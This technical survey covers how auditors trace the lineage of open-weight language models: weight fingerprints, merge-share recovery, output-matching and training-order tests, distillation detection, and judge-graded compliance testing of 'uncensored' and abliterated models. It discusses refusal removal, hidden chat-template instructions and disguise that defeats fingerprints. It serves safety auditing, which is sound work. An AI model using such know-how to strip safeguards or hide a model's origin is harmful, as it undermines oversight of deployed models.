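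These results are good, but auditors usually need to know more than the tool can identify. Its reference collection contains 37 foundation models, so a scan identifies the base model and not the immediate parent. For example, a GGUF copy of an abliterated Qwen model would match the original Qwen. To find the abliterated parent, the auditor has to consider it as a candidate and fingerprint it herself.

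The tool can also confuse fine-tunes with compressed copies. It classified Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a fine-tune, as a quantized copy because the model's cosine similarity with Llama 2 was 0.9998. Conversely, it labels heavily compressed copies as fine-tunes, with a note that they may be copies. Removing a model's refusals may also change its weights very little, so an auditor who discards every apparent copy could miss some of the models she is looking for.

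### Working out what went into a merge

Most merging methods average the parents' weights, at least approximately. The samples come from the same positions in every model, so the merge's sample is the same average of its parents' samples. If y is the sample from the merge and xᵢ the sample from candidate parent i, then

y ≈ Σ αᵢxᵢ, with Σ αᵢ = 1,

where αᵢ is that parent's share. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in one parent, 0.30 in the other and 0.44 in the merge. The first parent's share is (0.44 − 0.30) / (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.7. The tool finds the shares that fit best across about half a million sampled weights.

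The parents of a merge are usually fine-tunes of one base model, with cosines of 0.99 or more, so very different shares would fit almost equally well without the condition that they add up to one. With it, the tool can subtract the base model x₀ from both sides:

y − x₀ ≈ Σ βᵢ(xᵢ − x₀).

Only the changes made by each parent's maker remain. These changes usually point in unrelated directions, so their shares are much easier to separate.

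The published recipe for Monarch-7B gives its three parents weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. These add up to 1.009, and a share of −0.01 for the base model brings the total to one, allowing for rounding.

The tool recovered Monarch-7B's recipe but labelled the model "ambiguous". It labels a model a merge only if a mixture of parents removes at least 30% of the error left by the best single parent, because an ordinary fine-tune can reach about 25% by chance. Monarch-7B reached 22%. Two of its parents had changed in nearly the same way, and the merging method had randomly discarded some of the changes.

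The shares are meaningful only if the candidate list includes the true parents. When the developers tested AlphaMonarch-7B, a descendant of Monarch-7B, with its grandparents on the list but not its parent, one grandparent received a share of 0.44. Monarch-7B received 1.000 when it was on the list, and the other candidates received roughly zero. An auditor who omits the uncensored parent of a merge may therefore get plausible shares for the wrong models.

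### How often a match could be false

With no false matches in 107 comparisons, the false-match rate could still be as high as 3/107, or about 2.8% per comparison, by the rule of three. At that rate, a full scan comparing a model with 37 unrelated models would produce about one false match on average. Scanning all 441,895 text-generation models on Hugging Face could produce about 460,000.

This is the highest false-match rate consistent with the test. The real rate is probably much lower, because the developers chose difficult comparisons, while many on the hub would be easy because the models have different numbers of layers. But the test is too small to confirm that the rate is lower. Showing that at most one unrelated model in 1,000 gets a false match would take roughly 111,000 comparisons without a false match.

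Even 2.8% is too optimistic, because the 15 models in the *modelDNA* test came from only six families, so the comparisons aren't independent. Testing ten fine-tunes of Llama 2 against Qwen2.5 is almost the same as making one comparison ten times. Thakur and Khoury point out that the effective sample size depends on the number of independently trained models, not the number of pairs. With n such models for comparison, the lowest false-match rate their method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1). Their Llama 2 study had seven, so the lowest rate it could guarantee was 12.5%, even though every unrelated model scored below 0.001 and every descendant above 0.3.

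The independence test from Zhu and colleagues largely avoids this problem because its p-values come from a mathematical argument rather than a collection of examples. Testing 441,895 models against 37 others takes about 16 million comparisons. With a cut-off of 10⁻¹⁰, the expected number of false matches is 0.002, and the related models in their study had p-values far below that cut-off. The guarantee covers only models with the same architecture. An auditor can use quick scans to find candidates and then run the independence test on those that matter.

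### Disputes over copied models

False matches have consequences outside research. In July 2025 an anonymous group accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. According to *modelDNA*, the group compared how the spread of the attention weights changed from layer to layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Huawei denied the accusation. The group's analysis later went offline, and no neutral party could rerun it.

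The group reported that unrelated models usually have correlations of about 0.3 to 0.7 and derived ones above 0.9. That makes 0.927 suspicious, but the group that supplied these ranges also made the accusation. A correlation across a few dozen layers is also weaker evidence than a cosine similarity across half a million weights.

The outcome was clearer for Llama3-V, an image-and-text model. In June 2024 others showed that its makers had copied much of it from a MiniCPM model. Part of the evidence came from Llama3-V's answers to questions about rare ancient Chinese inscriptions. *modelDNA* identifies the source as MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, while Zhang and Goldstein name a later version, MiniCPM-o v2.6. The investigation, like the one into Reflection-70B, depended on people with the right skills happening to take an interest, which is unlikely for an obscure fine-tune.

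### Comparing models of different shapes

Cosine similarity needs two matrices of the same size, so it can't compare a model with a smaller one made from it. Ritch designed Spanner, a distance between models, to get round this:

1. Find the tokens that all the models have in common. There were 24,554 in the main experiments.
2. For each layer, calculate how strongly it connects each of these tokens to every other one. The resulting table has the same size for every model, however large the layer is.
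3. Compress the tables for each layer into a list of numbers, its fingerprint.
4. Compare the two models by the range of patterns that can be made by combining their layers' fingerprints, known as the span.

The distance is the angle between the two spans:

D = arccos(s / √(r₁r₂)).

Here r₁ and r₂ are the numbers of independent layer fingerprints in the two models, and s measures how much the spans overlap. The distance ranges from 0 for identical models to π/2, or about 1.571, for models with no overlap. If someone removes four layers from a 28-layer model, the remaining 24 still match, so the distance should be arccos(24/√(24 × 28)) = 0.388. Ritch measured the same value. In the full calculation, Spanner treats the two main parts of each layer separately and then pools them.

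The table shows some typical distances. The quantized figures come from one model each, and the others are medians.

| Relationship | Distance |
|---|---|
| Original and 8-bit copy | 0.020 |
| Parent and fine-tune | 0.141 |
| Parent and merge | 0.146 |
| Original and 4-bit copy | 0.258 |
| Original and 3-bit copy | 0.528 |
| Parent and model with continued general training | 1.441 |
| Independent models from different developers | 1.568 |

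A 4-bit copy is further from its original than a typical fine-tune is from its parent, even though the copy's maker didn't intend to change the model's behaviour. Distance therefore doesn't show whether somebody altered a model on purpose. The other tool had the same problem with compressed copies.

Ritch tested Spanner on 83 documented parent–child pairs and 2,625 pairs of independent models. At a cut-off that allowed 1% false matches, Spanner found 82 of the 83. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) describes another method that works across shapes, which summarises each matrix by its singular values. The hardest test in that paper measures how often models from the same series come out closer than unrelated ones. Spanner got the order right 89% of the time and the older method 77%, though Ritch couldn't reproduce the older method's published score of 85%. Most models in those series had separate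 initial training, so the test only partly measures ancestry.

Spanner's main advantage is that it is faster and cheaper to run. It fingerprints each model once, and each comparison then takes milliseconds. Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 models of eight billion parameters with one another would take about 17 hours and cost $30 on a rented graphics processor. AWM, an earlier method that did slightly better on its own benchmark, would take 86 days and cost about $3,700. These figures exclude downloading. At two bytes per weight, the models total about 16 TB, which would take about a day and a half to download at one gigabit per second.

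A 1% false-match rate is much too high for comparing 1,000 models with one another. They form 499,500 possible pairs, so if most were unrelated, there would be nearly 5,000 false matches. An auditor would need a stricter cut-off and some way of confirming the remaining matches.

### Checking the declared parents

In a Spanner survey of 231 models, a mixture of official releases and community derivatives, Ritch found mismatches for two of 101 declared parents. Ritch doesn't describe selecting the models at random, and without random selection the 2% rate describes only these models. Even if the 101 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong parents would run from about 0.2% to 7%.

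Listings where the model is closer to another model than to its listed parent may be more important for a safety audit. Eight models from a set of training runs called FRPO are listed with Qwen3-1.7B, the instruction-trained version, as their parent. Their distance from it is 0.287, but only 0.003 to 0.004 from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the version before instruction training. If the Base version is the true parent, an auditor who relied on the listings would measure any loss of refusals against the wrong model.

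Qwen3-1.7B-Base-pruned-medium shows the opposite pattern. Its listing names the Base version, but its remaining weights almost exactly match the instruction-trained one.

Test sets for lineage methods also contain mistakes. AWM's benchmark labels Qwen2.5-7B and an Nvidia reasoning model as related, but the Nvidia model's card names a different parent. Spanner gave the pair a distance of 1.567, which counts as a miss under the benchmark's label but was probably correct.

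### Heavy retraining and pruning

The more training a derivative receives, the less it resembles its parent. On Thakur and Khoury's scale, where 1 means identical, two lightly trained descendants of Llama 2 scored 0.995 and 0.996, while CodeLlama, which was trained much more heavily on code, scored 0.336. That is still far above the scores of unrelated models. Spanner separates retrained models from unrelated ones less clearly. A model with continued general training typically scores 1.441 and an unrelated one 1.568, and some retrained models were almost indistinguishable from unrelated ones. Such models receive a sizeable share of the hub's downloads, so the problem affects more than a few unusual cases.

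A shared random starting point can become hard to detect after training. Ritch compared two training runs of Pythia-410M that began with identical weights and used nearly the same text. The distance between them grew from 0 to 1.55 by the end. But *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on the starting point that still identified a model's descendants after further training on children's stories or computer code. If a heavily retrained model fails one test, that is therefore weak evidence that it has no ancestor.

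The effect of pruning depends on what it removes. Setting scattered weights to zero preserves the matrices' shape and much of their content. Thakur and Khoury removed 85% of the weights from small test networks, and the pruned networks still scored at least 0.58, compared with at most 0.20 for unrelated networks. Removing whole units is more disruptive and gives a typical Spanner distance of 1.056.

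Llama-3.2-1B combines both difficulties, because Meta pruned it from Llama-3.1-8B and then trained it to imitate larger models. It was the only one of 83 children that Spanner missed, at a distance of 1.565. Yet the second version of Zhu and colleagues' test, which can compare individual layers, identified which layers of Llama-3.1-8B Meta had kept. An auditor who suspects pruning should therefore compare layers as well as whole models.

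The *modelDNA* tool can't read repositories that contain only an older PyTorch file format, which excluded 4 of the 41 planned base models. Deliberate disguise can also defeat some fingerprints. An auditor should therefore record models without a match as untraced rather than original, and report how many there are.

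## Recovering lineage from outputs, and the case of distillation

An auditor can't always get a model's weights, for example when a company offers a fine-tune only through a paid service. She can still send prompts to the model and compare its answers with those of possible ancestors. Fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's behaviour unchanged, so a derivative tends to answer like its parent. But models can also answer alike because they were trained on similar text, or because one was trained on the other's answers.

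### Counting matching tokens

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a test that uses only the first token of each answer. To check whether a model descends from a suspected parent, an auditor takes these steps:

1. Write a large set of unfinished sentences, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". Phrases like "To be or not to" are no use, because almost every model continues them the same way.
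2. Send them to both models and calculate μ, the share of prompts on which the next tokens match.
3. Calculate the same share for the tested model and each of several control models. These should resemble the suspected parent but can't be ancestors of the tested model, so their match rates show how often unrelated models agree.
4. Compare μ with each control's match rate μᵢ. For T prompts, where m is the average of the two rates, z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2m(1 − m)/T), which converts to a p-value.
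5. Apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction, because more comparisons mean more chances of a false result. With k controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/k, the next at most 0.05/(k − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.

The auditor accepts the suspected parent only if every comparison passes. Suppose the tested model matches the suspected parent on 520 of 1,000 prompts and matches three controls on 450, 410 and 390. The comparison with the closest control gives z = 3.13 and a p-value of 0.0009, and the other two p-values are below 0.000001. The limits for the p-values are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three comparisons pass.

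An auditor with no particular suspect can list every plausible base model, take the one with the highest match rate and check that it beats all the others. The researchers used this version in their main experiments, which covered two sets of Hugging Face models. The first has ten base models of one to four billion parameters, plus 100 fine-tunes. The second has 57 smaller base models, 383 derivatives and 148 models with no known relatives. In the table, precision is the share of reported parents that were right, and recall is the share of true parents that the test found.

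| Prompts | Precision, first set | Recall, first set | Precision, second set | Recall, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, recall was 89% and 82%, and the researchers put precision at 90% to 95%. They got similar results from about 500 prompts by choosing ones on which the candidate models disagreed.

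Precision fell as the number of prompts rose, which is unusual for a statistical test. With more prompts, the test detects weaker similarities, some of which have nothing to do with descent. The 5% limit covers only chance in the choice of prompts, not the possibility that unusually similar models are unrelated.

The result also depends on the controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision dropped to 55% on the first set and below 10% on the second, which includes specialised models. Coding models resemble one another, so using only general models as controls makes an unrelated coding model look like the parent.

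All the candidate parents in these experiments were base models. An auditor looking for an uncensored parent would have to add it to the list, where it might match the tested model about as often as the original does. If so, neither would clearly beat the other, and the test would report no parent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this with a method that returns a small set of possible ancestors, guaranteed to include all the true ones with high probability.

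### A false match between two Pythia models

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where the matching test fails. Pythia-1.4b and Pythia-1.4b-deduped were trained separately on two versions of the same text collection, one with duplicates removed, yet their next tokens matched 79.8% of the time. A fine-tune of Pythia-1.4b matched it only 77.1% of the time, so no cut-off could accept the fine-tune and reject the unrelated model. None of the ten controls exceeded 65%, and the test would have declared the two Pythia models related with a p-value of about 0.00001.

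This experiment used excerpts from the training collection as prompts, which probably raised the match rate between the two models. Still, many developers train on overlapping collections of web text, so the problem extends beyond Pythia.

### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues propose a lineage test that isn't confounded by shared training data. Language models tend to remember text from late in their training better than text from early on, and fine-tuning doesn't entirely erase the difference. Developers normally shuffle their training text, so the order is random. An independent model may have learned from the same text, but how well it remembers each passage can't correlate with another developer's random order except by chance.

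The auditor takes a random sample of excerpts from the base model's training data. For each one, she calculates the log-probability that the tested model assigns to it and subtracts the log-probability that an unrelated reference model assigns to it. This corrects for some text being easy for any model to predict. She then measures the rank correlation between these differences and the excerpts' positions in the training order. The correlation is usually only between 0.001 and 0.1, but with enough excerpts it is unmistakable.

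The researchers tested just over 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models, and the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. Three of the weakest results came from small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. For the two Pythia models that the matching test had wrongly linked, the p-values were 0.96 and 0.15, correctly showing no link. The test also revealed a probable labelling error in an official release. Pythia-2.8b-deduped, which many researchers use, matched the training order of the non-deduplicated version, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

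The main obstacle is that the base model's developer has to supply the training text in the order used in training. The developers of Pythia and OLMo publish theirs, but an outside auditor couldn't run the test on derivatives of Llama or Qwen unless Meta or Alibaba cooperated. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a reluctant developer could disclose part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia pages.

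The test also needs a lot of text. The researchers used 100,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each for Pythia and between one and five million for OLMo. They estimate that 64 million tokens would cost about $179 through a commercial service at May 2025 prices. If the service returns only text, an auditor can estimate the probabilities by sampling continuations. Sampling one continuation for each of three million excerpts gave a p-value of 0.00016 for OLMo-7B.

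Sometimes an auditor has only text that a model has already produced, such as posts from a suspected bot. The researchers tried two approaches for this case:

- They counted phrases that the text shared with each stage of the training data. They say this takes several hundred thousand tokens, but their results suggest that it takes more. For an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens and 0.025 with 1.28 million.
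- They repeated the last part of the base model's training with the data in a different order, then checked whether the original model found the text more probable than the retrained copies did. This took only 320 tokens for a very small model. For the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, though the results varied widely.

Retraining a large model is expensive. In the small-model experiments, retraining also stopped working once someone had fine-tuned the model on about 1% as many documents as its original training used.

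### Inferring the direction of descent

The match rate between two models is symmetric, so it can't show which is the parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) infers the direction of descent from what each model has learned. Fine-tuning on a task raises the likelihood that a model assigns to that task's training examples, and its children inherit the gain.

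Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model on maths to make model M, and someone else fine-tunes M on translation to make model T. The average log-likelihood per token changes as follows:

| From | To | Maths | Translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | M | +0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| M | T | 0 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| Base | T | +0.4 | +0.3 | 0.1 |
| T | M | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

A true parent and child should differ by a gain on exactly one task. The method, TRACE-Edge, therefore scores each possible parent-child pair by taking the largest gain and subtracting the second-largest gain or the size of the largest loss, whichever is greater. It then finds the tree with the highest total score. Here that is base → M → T, which scores 0.7, while making both models children of the base scores only 0.5. A simpler version, TRACE-Set, lists the tasks on which each model has clearly improved over the base and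 looks for a parent whose list is one task shorter.

The researchers built 25 family trees of seven or nine models each, using three base models and seven tasks. The table shows how often each method chose the right parent. "Similar examples" are examples the models had not trained on, taken from the same datasets.

| Method | With the training examples | With similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Set | 84% | 50% |
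| TRACE-Edge | 74% | 56% |
| Tree built from match rates | 62% | 51% |
| Every model assigned to the base | 32% | 32% |

The method is useful with the actual training examples. Without them, it is only slightly better than match rates, and on trees of models derived from Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE-Edge chose the right parent only 23% of the time, less often than always naming the base model would have. Distances between the models' weights recovered every link in these trees but not which model in each pair was the parent.

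The conditions were favourable because Ogawa and colleagues supplied the base model and a complete list of tasks, included every model in each family and left out merges. An auditor on Hugging Face seldom knows what an unknown user trained a model on, and many intermediate models may be missing. Abliteration by direct weight editing is a further problem, because it involves no training examples and so produces no gain of this kind.

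### Models that behave alike

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapts a method that geneticists use to compare populations. The researchers have each model continue 128 short passages, 32 times each, and record how often each continuation occurs. They compare only the first four characters of each continuation, because models divide words into tokens differently. The distance between two models is −ln S, where S is the cosine similarity of their frequencies, and a standard algorithm turns the distances into a tree.

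PhyloLM mostly grouped 111 open and 45 closed models into their known families. The exceptions included Pythia, OPT and Falcon, unrelated families that were trained on versions of the same web archive and appeared mixed together. Its tree puts every model at the end of a branch, so Mistral 7B appears beside its own fine-tunes instead of above them.

Ritch compared PhyloLM with the weight-based Spanner. At a 1% rate of false matches, Spanner identified 82 of the 83 parent–child pairs and PhyloLM identified 55. The typical distances show where the two methods disagree, but their scales differ, so only distances in the same column can be compared.

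| Relationship | Spanner (weights) | PhyloLM (outputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and fine-tune | 0.141 | 0.249 |
| Original and pruned, then distilled model | 1.565 | 0.441 |
| Unrelated models from the same laboratory | 1.568 | 0.779 |
| Unrelated models from different laboratories | 1.568 | 1.159 |

Unrelated models from the same laboratory have more similar outputs than models from different laboratories, but their weights are just as far apart. An auditor who relied on outputs could therefore mistake two separately trained models from Google for relatives. The risk is greatest when tracing heavily altered derivatives, because an ordinary fine-tune is usually much closer to its parent than two unrelated models from one laboratory are to each other.

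Comparing outputs can also reveal a relationship that comparing weights misses. The one model Spanner missed, Llama-3.2-1B, was pruned and trained to imitate larger models, and models made this way still behave like their originals.

### Finding a student's teacher

In distillation, one model (the student) learns from the answers of another (the teacher). The student usually starts from existing weights, often those of a third model. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started from the weights of a Qwen model, which is its parent by weights, and learned from the answers of DeepSeek-R1, which is only its teacher.

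General similarity of outputs is a poor way to identify a distilled model's teacher. In the cases Ritch examined, the median PhyloLM distance between student and teacher was 0.987, compared with 0.796 between the teacher and the student's parent. The seven cases are too few and too widely spread to show that distillation drove the models apart, but they give little support to Ritch's advice to use PhyloLM to detect distillation.

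*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) got better results by comparing the student with an earlier version of the same model. The method collects answers from each candidate teacher and calculates how much more probability the student assigns to them than the earlier version does. The candidate with the largest increase is the likely teacher. Out of ten candidates, the method picked DeepSeek-R1 for all seven real students that had learned from it.

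This method needs the teacher's written reasoning as well as its final answers. With the answers alone, it got none of the seven right, a serious limitation for commercial models that hide their reasoning. It is much better at ranking candidates than at deciding whether any of them is the teacher. A cut-off that was right 86% of the time on the researchers' own student models was right only 54% of the time on the real ones. Detection is easier if the teacher's developer has hidden a statistical pattern, or watermark, in the teacher's text. The method in *Watermark Basins* (2026) flagged at least 96% of students for every teacher tested.

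### Is a distilled student a derivative?

On one view, a model descends only from the models whose weights it inherited. *Stemma* (2026), which presents another output-based test, similarly does not count models as related merely because their training or performance is similar. This definition has a practical advantage, because weights can carry flaws that nobody has tested for. Ogawa and colleagues cite evidence that attack prompts developed on a base model work better on its fine-tunes than prompts developed on unrelated models do. A student built on a different base has no such link to its teacher.

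The opposing view is that a student inherits whatever it learns from its teacher, including harmful behaviour. If someone trains a safety-trained Qwen model on an uncensored model's answers to harmful requests, a family tree based on weights shows only the Qwen model as the parent. But it is hard to decide how much training on a teacher's answers should count as descent. Rawat and colleagues could identify a teacher after a student had trained on just 32 of its answers, and one of the real models they examined had learned from several teachers. If so little training counts, a large share of recent models might descend from one another.

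Whether an audit traces lineage by weights or by teaching changes both which models belong in it and the result. For example, the derivatives of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in the *Safety Direction Adapter* harvest belong to a Qwen family by weights and a DeepSeek family by teaching. Suppose a parent without safety training answers 80% of harmful requests, the teacher answers 5% and the student 30%. The student is much safer than its parent, but compared with its teacher it seems to have lost safety training that the weights it started from never had.

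The parent whose weights the student started from is a better baseline than the teacher for measuring inherited safety, because the comparison shows what the student's training changed. The auditor should record the teacher separately, as with a training dataset, since it may explain the change. A safe teacher is weak evidence of a safe student. If the training examples were all maths solutions, they included none of the teacher's refusals, and training on them may even have weakened the refusal behaviour the student inherited from its parent.

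## Testing the chosen models automatically

Once an auditor has chosen her models and traced their parents, she has to run them. Fifty requests to each of 200 models produce 10,000 answers, too many to read by hand, so a program runs the models and another language model, the judge, grades what they write. The usual steps are:

1. Download each repository at a fixed version. An adapter also needs its parent, and a GGUF repository may hold several quantized files, so the auditor has to choose one and record which.
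2. Load the model with the right chat template, which turns a conversation into the text that the model reads.
3. Send every model the same requests with the same settings.
4. Have the judge sort each answer into a category, such as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.
5. Do the same for the parent and compare the two results.

The chat template is easy to overlook. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes it as a small program that runs before every reply. GGUF files include it, while other formats usually keep it in a separate file. The template adds the markers that separate the user's message from the model's answer. With the wrong markers, a model may continue the user's sentence instead of answering it, and the judge then grades behaviour that no ordinary user would see.

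A chat template can add instructions the user never sees, so an uploader can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. An auditor who wants to know how a model behaves for users should run it with its own template. To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, she should run the derivative and its parent with the same template.

### Comparing a derivative with its parent

Suppose a derivative complies with 40% of harmful requests and its model card names a parent that complies with 10%. Fine-tuning seems to have added 30 percentage points. But the weights show that the true parent is another model, which complies with 35%, so the real increase is 5 points. Sending more requests would measure the wrong difference more precisely without exposing the mistake.

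The derivative and its parent should receive identical requests, so that the auditor can compare them request by request. Suppose she sends 200 requests to the derivative and its true parent, with these results:

| | Parent complies | Parent doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative complies | 60 | 20 |
| Derivative doesn't comply | 10 | 110 |

The derivative complied with 80 requests and the parent with 70. The 170 requests on which they agree add nothing to the difference, which comes entirely from the other 30. If b is the number of requests with which only the derivative complied, c the number with which only the parent did, and n the total, then

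difference = (b − c)/n = (20 − 10)/200 = 5 points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √29.5/200 = 2.7 points.

If she had sent each model a different set of 200 requests, the standard error would have been 4.8 points. Even the paired comparison gives a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 10.3 points, so she can't rule out that fine-tuning made no difference. With 800 requests and the same proportions, the interval would run from 2.3 to 7.7 points.

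### A test of twenty uncensored models

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) used a keyword search to find models, then tested a selection of them. The search covered repository names, tags and model cards, with terms such as "uncensored", "abliterat*", "jailbreak*" and "unsafe". After removing other kinds of models, mainly classifiers and image generators, Sokhansanj had 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025.

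The search terms also included "roleplay" and "role-play". Fine-tuning a model to play a fictional character doesn't necessarily remove any refusals, so the list probably contains models that nobody meant to uncensor. The test can't show how many, because 18 of the 20 altered models that Sokhansanj ran have "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names and none has "roleplay".

Sokhansanj compared these 20 with five unaltered models. Each model received 50 requests, which DeepSeek R1 had drafted and Sokhansanj had edited. Sokhansanj avoided the standard public test sets because people who remove refusals may train on those. All but three of the requests were plain, with no trick to get round a refusal. On average, the altered models complied in part or in full with 80.0% of the requests, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%.

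A gap of 61 points is far too large to be an accident of the particular requests, and is good evidence that models advertised as uncensored usually do refuse less. Sokhansanj also argues that the 20 models represent the whole list, because they cover its main families, sizes and levels of compression, but the selection rule makes that doubtful. A script ranked the candidates in each family by number of parameters, with extra weight for releases from the previous six months, and kept the top one, so a small or old model had almost no chance of being selected.

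The most common size among the listed models is roughly 8.1 billion parameters, which about 1,750 of them, a fifth of the total, have. The smallest model tested has 14 billion. Sokhansanj found no relationship between size and compliance, but that finding doesn't extend to the small models that most people can run.

The tested models also differ from the list in their mix of families. Llama models make up 51% of the list, but only three of the 20 tested models have Llama in their names. Ten have Qwen in their names, although Qwen 2 and Qwen 3 together account for 18% of the list. The rule of one model per family evidently defined families narrowly or had exceptions. Altered Llama models were among the least compliant in the test and altered Qwen models were among the most compliant, so an average weighted to match the list would probably be below 80%.

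The individual rates had a standard deviation of 11.4 points. For a random sample of 20 models, that would give a 95% interval of about five points either side of the average. Because these models were not chosen at random, the standard deviation describes only how much they differ from one another.

The 61-point gap also isn't the average increase in compliance from altering a model, because the comparison left out most of the altered models' parents. Judging by their names, only four of the 20 descend from one of the five unaltered models. WizardLM-Uncensored-Falcon-40b, for instance, had no Falcon model to be compared with. Among the unaltered models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B complied with 39% of requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. A derivative of the DeepSeek model that complied with 70% would be 31 points above its parent but 51 above the average of the five.

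A merged model must be compared with each of its parents. XortronCriminalComputingConfig, the most compliant model in the test, is a merge that includes BlackSheep-24B, which was also tested and refused more often. Compared with BlackSheep alone, the merge would seem to have lost few refusals, because BlackSheep had already lost most of its own.

### When a model fails to answer

Sokhansanj counted error messages and nonsense as non-compliance. For the altered models, 0.6% of the answers were errors and 2.6% were nonsensical, while the unaltered models produced neither. Excluding these answers raises the altered models' average compliance from 80.0% to about 83%, so the rule made little difference to the headline result.

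Broken output could greatly lower a single model's compliance rate. If a faulty template makes a model produce gibberish for 40 of 100 requests and the model complies with the other 60, its compliance rate is 60%, although it refused nothing. An audit of obscure repositories is likely to find more such failures than an audit of popular models. Most of the randomly drawn adapters described earlier, for example, didn't work with the specified parent. The auditor should therefore report failures separately and check that each model can answer harmless questions before she counts a lack of compliance as refusal.

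### The download figures

An auditor who wants to weight these results by downloads should use the figures in the body of Sokhansanj's paper instead of the one in the abstract. Sokhansanj writes in the abstract that the top 5% of providers account for over 60% of downloads, but in the body the top five accounts have 60.6%. Five accounts are 0.4% of the 1,303, so downloads are much more concentrated than the abstract implies. The top ten accounts have 76.8% and the top 20 have 85.8%.

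Two more figures in the paper are inconsistent. It attributes 9.2 million downloads to repositories from the converter mradermacher, but only 2.76 million to all the GGUF repositories it analysed by format. Sokhansanj concludes that compressed copies receive just 10% of downloads and have little practical importance, but that conclusion is unsafe until somebody explains the discrepancy.

### Checking the judge

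Sokhansanj tried five language models as judges. Each sorted the same 300 randomly chosen answers into six categories, and Sokhansanj also labelled the answers by hand. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human labels.

| Judge | Same verdict on compliance | Same category of six |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97.3% | 85.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.3% | 82.0% |
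| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 89.0% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.3% | 57.3% |

The final results use GPT-5, which disagreed with the human verdict on compliance only once. Sokhansanj alone wrote the categories and labelled the answers, so their agreement shows that GPT-5 applied the rules as Sokhansanj did. A second human reader might have judged some answers differently.

With 20 models averaging 80.0% compliance and five averaging 19.2%, about 68% of all the answers in the test were compliant. A judge that called every answer compliant would therefore agree with the human labels about 68% of the time, roughly as often as Llama 3.3 70B, the lowest-scoring judge, did. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would have shown how weak that score is.

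The auditor should also measure the two kinds of error separately. Let r be the true compliance rate, s the share of compliant answers that the judge recognises and c the share of other answers that it recognises. The measured rate is then

r′ = sr + (1 − c)(1 − r).

If s and c are both 0.9, a true rate of 80% becomes 74% and a true rate of 19.2% becomes 25.4%. The judge's errors pull both rates towards the middle, and the gap shrinks from 61 points to 49. An auditor who has estimated s and c from hand-labelled answers can reverse the calculation:

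r = (r′ + c − 1)/(s + c − 1).

This works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates for every model. An uncensored model may open with a long disclaimer and then give full instructions, while its parent refuses in one sentence. If the judge classifies disclaimers as refusals, it will underestimate the derivative's compliance but not the parent's. The hand-labelled answers should include enough from both derivatives and parents to estimate the error rates for each group.

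### How the choice of requests changes the result

Compliance can depend more on the request than on the model. *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) tested five open-weight models, with 12 to 70 billion parameters, on seven kinds of wrongdoing. Each kind had 20 scenarios in which the user asks for help to cause the harm. Because the models' answers were partly random, each model received every scenario three times, which gave 300 answers per kind across the five models. A judge scored the harmful guidance in each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as compliance. The table also shows results for a more lenient rule and a stricter one.

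| Subject | Score of 4 or more | Score of 3 or more | Score of 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 56.7% | 85.7% | 88.0% |
| Scientific fraud | 21.7% | 69.7% | 75.7% |
| Labour exploitation | 5.7% | 49.7% | 66.7% |
| Election manipulation | 9.3% | 25.0% | 40.3% |
| Environmental crime | 0.7% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Corruption | 3.3% | 21.7% | 45.3% |
| Human trafficking | 1.7% | 14.7% | 23.7% |
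| Average | 14.2% | 41.6% | 53.4% |

An audit of these models with four trafficking requests for every surveillance request would find a compliance rate of 0.8 × 14.7 + 0.2 × 85.7 = 28.9%. With the proportions reversed, it would find 71.5%. The grading rule also changes the rate, with the average across all seven subjects at 53% under the lenient rule and 14% under the strict one.

Bugaud also split the variation in the scores by source. The subject explained 36% of it, the scenario within a subject another 26%, and the model only 15%. The rest came from individual models reacting differently to individual scenarios. These shares depend on the design, because Bugaud chose subjects that differ in how clearly the law forbids them, to bring out contrasts between subjects. With a narrower set of subjects, the model would have explained a larger share of the variation.

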